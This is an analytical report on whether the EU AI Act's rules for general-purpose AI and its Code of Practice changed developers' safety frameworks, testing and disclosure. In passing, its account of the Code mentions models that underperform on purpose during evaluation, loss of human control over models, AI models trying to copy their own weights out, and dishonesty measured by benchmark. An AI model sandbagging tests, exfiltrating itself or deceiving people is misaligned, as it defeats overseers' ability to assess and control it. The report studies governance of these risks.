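# Early evidence on whether the EU rules for general-purpose AI changed developers' safety practice

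## What the EU rules require and what outsiders can see of it

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules concern finished AI systems, such as software for border control or law enforcement, but one chapter concerns the general-purpose AI models inside such systems. The Act defines these as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The large models behind chatbots are typical examples. Since 2 August 2025, any company that places a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it. If the model is among the most capable, the company must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act calls these companies providers, though most people would call them developers. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises them.

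The Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it is specific to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products that other companies build. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

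### The duties in Articles 53 and 55

Article 53 covers every general-purpose model. As the text stands in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must do four things:

- write technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
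- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for respecting rightsholders who have reserved their works from text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

Of these, only the training data summary has to be public. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties but must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. This exemption does not cover open models with systemic risk.

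Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technology, gives them in full on its AI Act website, on a page titled *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Developers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack. They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model.

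Article 55 is short for such a large subject. It contains no list of risks, no description of a good test and no threshold for acceptable risk.

### Three dates

The duties began to apply to new models on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. During that first year, the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them to improve how they assess and mitigate risk, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission gives no example there of a practice that a developer changed as a result.

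The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model for evaluation, require measures against a risk, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover. The Commission still calls the dialogues its first tool of choice and keeps these powers for cases where talking is not enough.

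The duties apply from 2 August 2027 to models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as two years to bring them into compliance. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, were on sale in July 2025, so anything their developers publish about them before August 2027 comes ahead of the legal deadline.

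The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and gave developers of high-risk AI systems more time to comply. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that the dates for general-purpose models did not change. The gap between when the duties took effect and when enforcement starts could help show the effect of the rules, because a developer that changed its practice only in the summer of 2026 may have been reacting to the threat of fines. However, California's SB 53 has required safety frameworks from large developers since 1 January 2026, which is within that gap, so the effects of the two laws are harder to separate.

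### The Code of Practice

European standards bodies would normally turn broad legal duties into detailed instructions, but that can take years. In *From Code to Compliance*, a brief for the think tank interface, Soder and Prović (2025) describe the code of practice as the bridge until those standards are ready. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, more than 1,000 people took part, and the Commission published the result on 10 July 2025. The *Code of Practice* (2025) has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a chapter on safety and security for models with systemic risk.

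Signing the *Code of Practice* is voluntary, and most of the large developers signed. The legal duties apply whether or not a developer signs. Developers that stay outside the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A year before enforcement began, Soder and Prović forecast that companies outside the Code might face closer scrutiny, which would make signing the practical route for most.

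It is unclear how many companies the safety chapter covers. Its drafters assumed 5 to 15, according to their statement at the top of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an English copy of the text. Soder and Prović put the number of models above the compute threshold at about 33 in July 2025 and saw a mismatch. Some of that mismatch comes from comparing companies with models, since one company can have several models above the threshold. But the drafters themselves cited estimates of hundreds of such models within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update the threshold.

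### The safety chapter in the order a developer meets it

A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a standing document on which severe risks the company tracks, how it tests for them and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires the framework to explain when in a model's life the company runs quick, lighter tests, and which "systemic risk tiers" it uses. These tiers are the Code's form of capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. The framework must also list the safeguards for each tier, say who in the company is responsible for what, and forecast when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached so far. Outsiders can easily check whether a published framework includes this forecast. The company must approve the framework at least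 two weeks before it releases the model and give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days of approval. At least once a year, it must review whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. Each new version needs a changelog.

Next the company identifies the risks of the particular model. It runs its own structured search across public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Whatever that search turns up, the chapter requires it to assess four risks every time:

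- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: help with attacks or accidents, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors";
- loss of control: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
- cyber offence: "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems";
- harmful manipulation: the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

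For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. It then gathers background information that does not depend on the model, tests the model, works out the pathways to harm, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and monitors the model after release. The testing rules are the most demanding. Testers must match the skill of a relevant malicious user and guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. The rules on estimating risk are much looser, and an estimate can be a single word such as "moderate".

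Besides the company's own testing, the chapter requires independent external evaluation by qualified people with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. There are two exceptions. A company that searches early, for instance through a public call, and still finds nobody suitable may go ahead, but it must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty. The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which broadly means that it scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks and opens no materially different route to harm. Any model on the market before the Code's publication can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's process, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

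The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must use measurable tiers defined by capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory's framework therefore needs a tier for harmful manipulation as well as one for biological weapons. The company adds a safety margin to allow for imperfect tests, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. If the risks are unacceptable, it must not proceed. It must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add protection and repeat the assessment. The company proposes and justifies its own limit for acceptable risk, and the chapter sets no common one.

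Safeguards come in two groups. Safety mitigations affect what the model does for its users. The chapter's examples include filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse certain requests and limiting access to vetted users. It doesn't require any of them, but whatever the company picks must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Security mitigations protect the model from theft and unauthorised access, and the rules for them are more specific. The company must plan for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to 1 million euros, and for insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out. A model less capable than one that anybody can already download is exempt from the security rules.

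Before releasing a model, the company writes a Model Report describing the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office. The report must include a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that reasoning would fail, the relevant test results and how the testers got them, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from external evaluators. The company must send the report to the AI Office by release day, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the chapter allows a delay of up to 15 business days, with an interim report in the meantime. For its most capable models, a company normally sends an update at least every six months.

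One commitment requires the company to assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. The chapter presumes it is enough for a board committee to oversee the risk, the executives who run research or products to manage it, another executive with no such role to monitor them, and an audit function to check the whole arrangement. Another commitment requires the company to report serious incidents by a deadline that runs from when it learns that its model was involved. It has two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model's weights), ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

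### What reaches the public

Nearly all of this paperwork goes to the AI Office. The table sets out who receives each document.

| Document | Who receives it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Training data summary | Everyone | The full summary |
| Technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Whatever the developer volunteers |
| Information for companies building on the model | Those companies | Whatever the developer volunteers |
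| Safety framework | AI Office, unredacted | A summary, if necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk |
| Model Report | AI Office, unredacted | A summary, on the same condition |
| Serious incident reports | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No required publication |

Signatories publish the two summaries "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The chapter names nobody else to judge what is necessary, so the company decides in the first instance. It may also remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, and it need not publish a summary of the Model Report for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The summaries need only include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards in place.

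The AI Office cannot freely share the information it receives. Articles 53 and 55 of the Act require authorities to treat the information they obtain, including trade secrets, according to the confidentiality rules in Article 78. The *Code of Practice* applies the same protection to the technical documentation and allows the AI Office to request only the items strictly necessary for its task.

Developers may publish more than the minimum, and the Code allows them to file a Model Report through a public link. Many also publish a system card with each model, a document on its tests, risks and safeguards. A system card may overlap heavily with a Model Report, but nobody outside the company and the AI Office can tell how much the company left out of the card. Soder and Prović hoped that the Code would produce a first empirical record of how AI governance works inside these companies. The Code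 may well be producing that record, but in the AI Office's files rather than in public.

Public documents are therefore an incomplete record of practice, and they can understate or overstate what companies do. A company may run a test and never mention it. It may also describe a procedure in its framework that its staff follow only loosely, and outsiders have no unredacted version to check it against. Comparisons over time have the same weakness. If a developer's spring system card has no manipulation test and its autumn card has one, the company may have built a new test or begun to disclose an old one.

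### New documents, new tests, new safeguards

For the same reason it helps to separate three kinds of change that rules like these can bring about.

New documents are the easiest change for outsiders to see, such as a developer's first safety framework, an old framework rewritten in the Code's vocabulary, or a first training data summary. Anyone can check the date and the text, but these documents may describe only what the company was already doing.

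A test or assessment counts as new if the company did not do it before, such as measuring a model's ability to manipulate people or hiring an outside evaluator for a risk it used to judge alone. Evidence usually comes from system cards, and it is strongest where the card gives a method and results or the evaluator publishes separately. The Code helps somewhat with separate publication. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are also exempt from these requirements.

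A new safeguard changes what a model will do or who can access it. Examples include a stricter output filter, identity checks for users, and tighter protection of the weights. This kind of change affects risk most directly and is the hardest to confirm from papers. Outside researchers can test a filter by trying to get past it, but they cannot test the security of a data centre, so the public has to rely on what the company says about it.

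A change to a company's framework, testing or safeguards does not imply a change to the others. A company can rewrite its framework without testing anything new. It can also run a new test, find the risk acceptable and leave its safeguards alone, which the Code permits. Changes in who is responsible for risk inside a company don't fit neatly into any of these three categories. Outsiders mostly learn of them from a sentence in a framework, so they count as a new document until other evidence, such as a published account of an incident, shows that the new arrangement is used in practice.

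## What developers were already doing before August 2025

Several of the large developers that signed the Code had safety frameworks before the EU rules began to apply on 2 August 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first ones in 2023. Researchers therefore have to measure any change after August 2025 against what these companies had already promised and were already doing.

### The Seoul commitments

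In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to voluntary commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) committed each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If nothing could bring a risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Signatories also promised to assign responsibility for this work inside the company and to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing the risks.

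Much of the Code's safety chapter has a counterpart in the commitments that companies made at Seoul. The main difference is oversight, since the Seoul text names no supervisor and no penalty. Where companies could not publish details, they agreed to share them with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

Most companies met the deadline or came close. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one by March 2025, ten of them original Seoul signatories. Two more signatories, IBM and Samsung, had published similar documents. The other four signatories, Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai, appear in neither group. Meta (2025) dated its Frontier AI Framework 3 February 2025,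 and Google DeepMind (2025), Google's AI laboratory, dated the second version of its framework 4 February, both in the week before the French summit.

The Seoul promise, which had no legal force, had already led most of the leading developers to produce frameworks six months before the EU duties began, so the existence of a framework is weak evidence of an EU effect. Mistral AI is the obvious exception, because a first framework from the company after August 2025 would be a new document, though later than it promised in Seoul.

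### Four frameworks as they stood on 1 August 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in force from 14 May 2025 until February 2026, according to the list of versions on Anthropic's website. The policy sets "AI Safety Levels", which are packages of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. A model reaches the first threshold for weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic must apply level 3 to any model that reaches this threshold, or that it can't show is below it. At level 3, safeguards against misuse must hold up against persistent attempts to get round them, and security must protect the model's weights from most attackers, including criminal groups and terrorists.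 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 about a week after version 2.2 took effect, so these safeguards were in use before the EU duties began.

Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI tracks three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). The framework covers only risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

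Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework 2.0. It regularly tests its most powerful models, with an alert that should go off before a model reaches one of these levels, and then writes a response plan. The wording is looser than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The plan "may involve" pausing release or further development. The security levels are recommendations for the whole field, and the company thinks they will have limited value unless its competitors adopt them too.

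Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works backwards to the abilities that would make them possible. If a model would "uniquely enable" an essential part of a route to catastrophe, and Meta can't reduce that risk, it stops development. If a model gives significant help without being decisive, Meta doesn't release it. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold for stopping development high, because a model that does what other tools already allow doesn't reach it.

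The table compares the four with the risks that the Code tells signatories always to assess.

| Risk in the Code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Two thresholds | Thresholds for chemical and biological; nuclear and radiological under study | One threshold | Chemical and biological only |
| Cyber offence | Under assessment, no threshold | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Thresholds tied to outcomes |
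| Loss of control | Two thresholds for automated AI research | Two thresholds for self-improvement; related abilities under study | Two thresholds for undermining human control, two for AI research | None |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | None | None |

The last row shows the clearest gap between the frameworks and the Code. Anthropic recognised the risk from highly persuasive models but thought the capability was not yet understood well enough for a commitment. OpenAI tracked persuasion until April 2025, then dropped it. The Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, and nothing in these four documents suggested that a framework would add one after August 2025.

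Developers' practice also fell short of the Code in smaller ways. The Code requires safeguards for every tier, but Anthropic and OpenAI had not yet worked them out for some of their highest thresholds. Anthropic expected its second weapons threshold to require level 4 safeguards, which it planned to describe in a later update. The Code also calls for a forecast of when a company will exceed its current tier. Anthropic already made informal forecasts, but only of how much further training would improve a model's test results before the next round of testing.

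All four companies left themselves a choice about independent external evaluation. OpenAI would work with third parties if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind "may use" outside evaluators if it needed their expertise. Meta involved external experts in tests for cyber and weapons risks "when appropriate". Anthropic committed to seeking outside feedback on its reports, though for most decisions the feedback was meant to improve later methods and could come after the decision. The Code makes external evaluation the default and requires a company to justify leaving it out.

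Google DeepMind planned to report even less to governments. It aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities" only if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Under the Code, the AI Office receives a Model Report for each new model with systemic risk, whether or not the model has reached that level.

The Code added less to how companies assigned responsibility internally. OpenAI already had a group of safety leaders who made recommendations, executives who decided, and a board committee that oversaw them. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided on releases together and shared each decision with the board before going ahead. The companies were also copying one another and converging on a common format before any law required it. OpenAI acknowledged that its reports on capabilities and safeguards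 parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for which risks to track. All four of Meta's criteria appear in OpenAI's list of five.

### How much of the draft Code already had precedent

In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) collected quotations relevant to each measure in the safety part of the Code's third draft. They searched safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They found relevant quotations from at least five companies for most of the measures, and from fewer than three for a smaller group.

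The study by Stelling and colleagues is good evidence that most of what the drafters wrote was already in the industry's own documents, but much weaker evidence that companies were doing it. Stelling and colleagues counted any quotation relevant to a measure, so a company's statement that it "may" use outside testers could count toward a measure that would require them. They did not present the mapping as an assessment of legal compliance. They also studied the third draft, which had 16 safety commitments. The final chapter has ten, so a measure with wide precedent in the draft may have been tightened, loosened or dropped by July 2025.

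METR's count from March 2025 is coarser because it wasn't matched to the Code, but it shows which commitments were common and which were rarer. METR checked the twelve published frameworks for nine elements. All twelve included a process for updating the document. Eleven covered the security of model weights, and eleven covered safeguards on release. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine stated when or how often the company would run tests. Eight had conditions for halting a release, and seven had conditions for halting development. Seven committed the company to testing that brings out a model's full abilities, one of the areas where the Code's requirements are strictest.

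The frameworks also differed in which risks they covered. METR found that biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were the most common concerns. It found persuasion in two of the twelve frameworks, OpenAI's and Nvidia's. METR had reviewed OpenAI's older version, and OpenAI dropped the category the following month, leaving Nvidia's as the only one of the twelve that covered it.

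### Did companies keep earlier promises?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined in 2024. The closest thing to a test of whether developers' promises turned into practice is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The researchers searched each company's own public documents up to 31 December 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

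The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The table shows results for the six highest scorers on the five commitments closest to the Code's safety chapter, along with the average for all 16 companies.

| Commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by adversarial teams | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 35% |
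| Sharing information on risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Public reporting | 100% | 71% | 86% | 71% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
| All eight commitments | 80% | 83% | 77% | 73% | 67% | 67% | 53% |

Only five of the 16 companies reported safety evaluations publicly: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had tested for all the risks named in the commitments, and only these two shared non-public information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Security of model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues give that average as 17% in one place and 23% in another because Palantir, a data analytics company, has a zero in their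 text and full marks in their score table.

The scores reflect disclosure as much as conduct. A company that kept a promise but published nothing about it got no point, even though there can be good reasons to say little about security. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Some commitments were so vague that Wang and colleagues questioned whether they meant anything. The researchers also disagreed with some companies' accounts of their own compliance. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but the commitment concerned sharing beyond public disclosure. Companies' statements about their own compliance with EU rules could be unreliable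 in the same way.

The results don't show that the White House commitments changed companies' behaviour. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices were closer to the commitments from the start. The same could be true of the Code. If the companies that sign are those already doing most of what it requires, good behaviour among signatories is weak evidence that signing had an effect. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether they acted differently than they would have without it. The White House commitments did not require this, though several companies published their own accounts. Wang and colleagues single out a web page where Anthropic lists the actions it has taken on each of its commitments.

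Some developers left at least one specific promise unkept for months. At the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

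### Practice was slipping in spring 2025

Developers' safety practice was also changing before August 2025, and in some respects it was getting worse. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 without a model card and published one about three weeks later. It defended the delay by describing the release as experimental, but the public could already use the model. Google had scored 86% on public reporting in the White House study, which used evidence that ended three months before the release.

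None of the commitments Google had made set a deadline for publishing a model card. The Seoul text includes public reporting of a model's capabilities and limitations but sets no deadline, and Google DeepMind's framework does not specify when test results should appear. The Code sets firmer deadlines, but only for reporting to the AI Office, so a developer could comply and still publish late. The problem was not limited to Google, as xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card.

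OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 was a different sort of change because the company announced it and gave reasons. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the solutions are societal. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would address persuasion in other ways, such as restricting political campaigning with its tools and investigating influence operations. These measures act mainly on how people use a product. They don't commit the company to measuring how persuasive a new model is before release, or to strengthening safeguards when it passes a threshold.

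The same revision introduced a clause allowing OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly, and it must still keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI presents the last condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. Google DeepMind similarly allowed for adjusting its recommended security levels if a model's abilities were not meaningfully different from those of widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks.

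A comparison that starts on 1 August 2025 could therefore miss an effect of the rules. If practice would otherwise have continued to slip, a company that held steady after that date may have been responding to the rules. But a few examples from one spring do not establish a trend, and Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards in the same months.

### Companies knew what was coming

The rules may also have changed developers' practice before August 2025, in which case the baseline already includes some of their effect. Companies had known the outline of the duties since the Act became law in 2024, and they could read successive drafts of the Code from November that year. In *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), OpenAI listed the duties for general-purpose models a year before they applied and said it would spend the following months preparing technical documentation. In September 2024 it signed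 the three core commitments of the EU's AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for early movers, including a commitment to work towards future compliance with the Act. It then took part in drafting the Code. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists policy proposals in the EU, the UK and the US among the influences on its design.

Developers also had a template four months before August 2025. In April, METR published an example safety framework based on the third draft of the Code. It published a later version in August, with sections that follow the Code, including ones on external assessors, incident response and a healthy risk culture (METR, 2025).

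Developers' existing practices also influenced the Code. When OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign, it said the Code reinforced safety measures it had pioneered, and credited its own work with helping to produce "a workable Code of Practice based on industry best practices". This is OpenAI's own account, but the dates support part of it, since its first framework came out in 2023, well before the drafting began. If the Code was modelled on what companies already did, they could comply with much of it without changing anything.

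Early preparation makes the effect of the rules look smaller than it was, because some of the change happened before the starting date. Delay would make it look larger. A company might have held back a new test it had planned anyway until the Code's requirements were final, and the test would then look like a result of the rules. Public documents rarely show which happened, but earlier baselines help. The White House scores stop at the end of 2024 and METR's count dates from March 2025, so both predate the final Code, though not the first draft. The first frameworks at Anthropic and OpenAI are the evidence least affected by the EU rules, because they came out before the EU had formally adopted the Act.

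There is no sign that developers changed their practice on persuasion in anticipation of the rules. The third draft of the code of practice, published in March 2025, listed harmful manipulation among the risks to assess. A month later OpenAI, which was taking part in the drafting, removed persuasion from its safety framework.

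## Who signed the code, who declined, and how their documents compare

Developers had about three weeks to study the final Code before the duties began. The AI Office planned to publish its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. By signing, a developer signals that it intends to adhere to the Code, and it gets "streamlined compliance" in return, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission also says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that signatories should have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways. UGGC Avocats, a French law firm, noted that the Commission had already announced stricter checks on companies that did not join.

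### What OpenAI and Anthropic said they were signing

A day after the code was published, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still examining the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. OpenAI announced on 11 July that it would sign, so it can't have spent much more than a day on the final version, though it had taken part in the drafting and most of the text was probably familiar.

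OpenAI said it would use the Code to show that it meets its duties under the Act. It listed examples of what it already did: its system cards, a public web page of safety test results, a network of outside experts who probe its models, and a published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI did not mention in the announcement any test, safeguard or document that it would have to add.

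Anthropic announced that it intended to sign and described the Code as a baseline for the transparency it had long argued for. It said the frameworks the Code requires "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy. It also asked for flexibility, arguing that companies were still working out how to assess the risks in the Code. It wanted industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, which the largest developers fund, to help set standards. Anthropic singled out chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for which its policy already had two thresholds, but did not mention harmful manipulation, which its policy had no threshold for.

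Both announcements are consistent with the record before August 2025, since much of what the two companies agreed to do in July was already in their own documents. But the announcements were also publicity, and a company has reasons to present a new obligation as existing practice. Neither company said publicly which parts of the Code would be new to it.

### The list of signatories

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By 9 September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories:

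- eight that had made the Seoul commitments in 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI
- thirteen others: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and Writer

xAI appears separately because it signed only the chapter on safety and security. The list is shorter than it was at the start, but the companies that Euronews named in August 2025, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral AI, are all still on it.

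The number of signatories is a poor measure of the safety chapter's reach, because the Commission describes that chapter as relevant only to the few developers of the most advanced models. For most of the smaller signatories, signing concerns documentation and copyright. A better measure is how many of the companies that had already made safety promises signed. Of the 16 Seoul companies, eight signed the whole Code and xAI signed one chapter. The seven that did not sign are Meta, Samsung, Naver, G42, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

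None of the leading Chinese developers has signed the code. The law still applies to them if they offer their models in the EU, and the Commission's information requests of late August 2026 went to Chinese companies too, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). However, they cannot use the simpler way of showing compliance that signatories have.

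Signatories also meet regularly with the regulator, the AI Office, which chairs a Signatory Taskforce on applying the Code. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that at the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained that evidence about how people use a model can inform the assessment of systemic risk after release. The AI Office also set out what developers should tell rightsholders about their web crawlers, the programs that collect text for training.

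At the same meeting, the AI Office took the view that "marginal risk" clauses, which let a company judge its model's risk against what other models already make possible, are acceptable only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure. The clause on competitors' safeguards that OpenAI added to its framework in April 2025 looks like this kind of provision. If signing the code changes what a company does, the change may come from meetings like this one, a year or more after it signs. Public documents would show the change only if the company then revised its framework.

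### xAI signed one chapter

xAI's announcement, on 31 July 2025, was a mixture of support and complaint. The company said it supported AI safety and would sign the safety chapter, but that other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation. It called the copyright provisions overreach. The European Commission says that xAI must therefore show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

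The order of events makes xAI one of the most interesting cases:

- In February 2025 it published a draft Risk Management Framework, its name for a safety framework, and promised a revised version within three months.
- On 9 July it released Grok 4, then its most capable model, without a system card.
- On 31 July it said it would sign the safety chapter.
- On 20 August, the date on both documents, it had a model card for Grok 4 and a new version of the framework.

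xAI had missed its own deadline for one document and had released Grok 4, a leading model, without documentation. It produced both missing documents within three weeks of announcing its signature. This is what one would expect if the Code had an effect, but no EU deadline explains the timing. The Act's duties don't apply to Grok 4 until August 2027, and the Code doesn't require a public model card for any model.

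xAI was under other pressure that summer. Its revised framework was already about three months late, and researchers at competing companies had publicly criticised the company in July for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report. Signing may have prompted xAI to finish documents it was already writing, or the same criticism may have led to both the signature and the documents, and the dates are consistent with either explanation.

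The new framework also looks different from what the Code describes. To be released, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. These numerical limits are easier to check than the looser wording in some other companies' frameworks, but the limit on dishonesty is lenient. Both limits also concern how a model behaves with its safeguards on, whereas the Code requires tiers defined by capability. A model could become much more able to help with a biological attack and still pass, as long as it refused often enough in the test.

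xAI's case is decent evidence that a reluctant developer published more after signing, but weaker evidence that it tested more or added safeguards.

### Meta refused

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign. In a LinkedIn post, which UGGC Avocats reproduced, he argued that the Code creates legal uncertainty for developers and contains measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", though he didn't name any of them. He wrote that this overreach would "throttle" the development and release of the most advanced models in Europe and hold back European companies that want to build on them. He also pointed to a letter in which more than 40 large European businesses asked the Commission to pause implementation.

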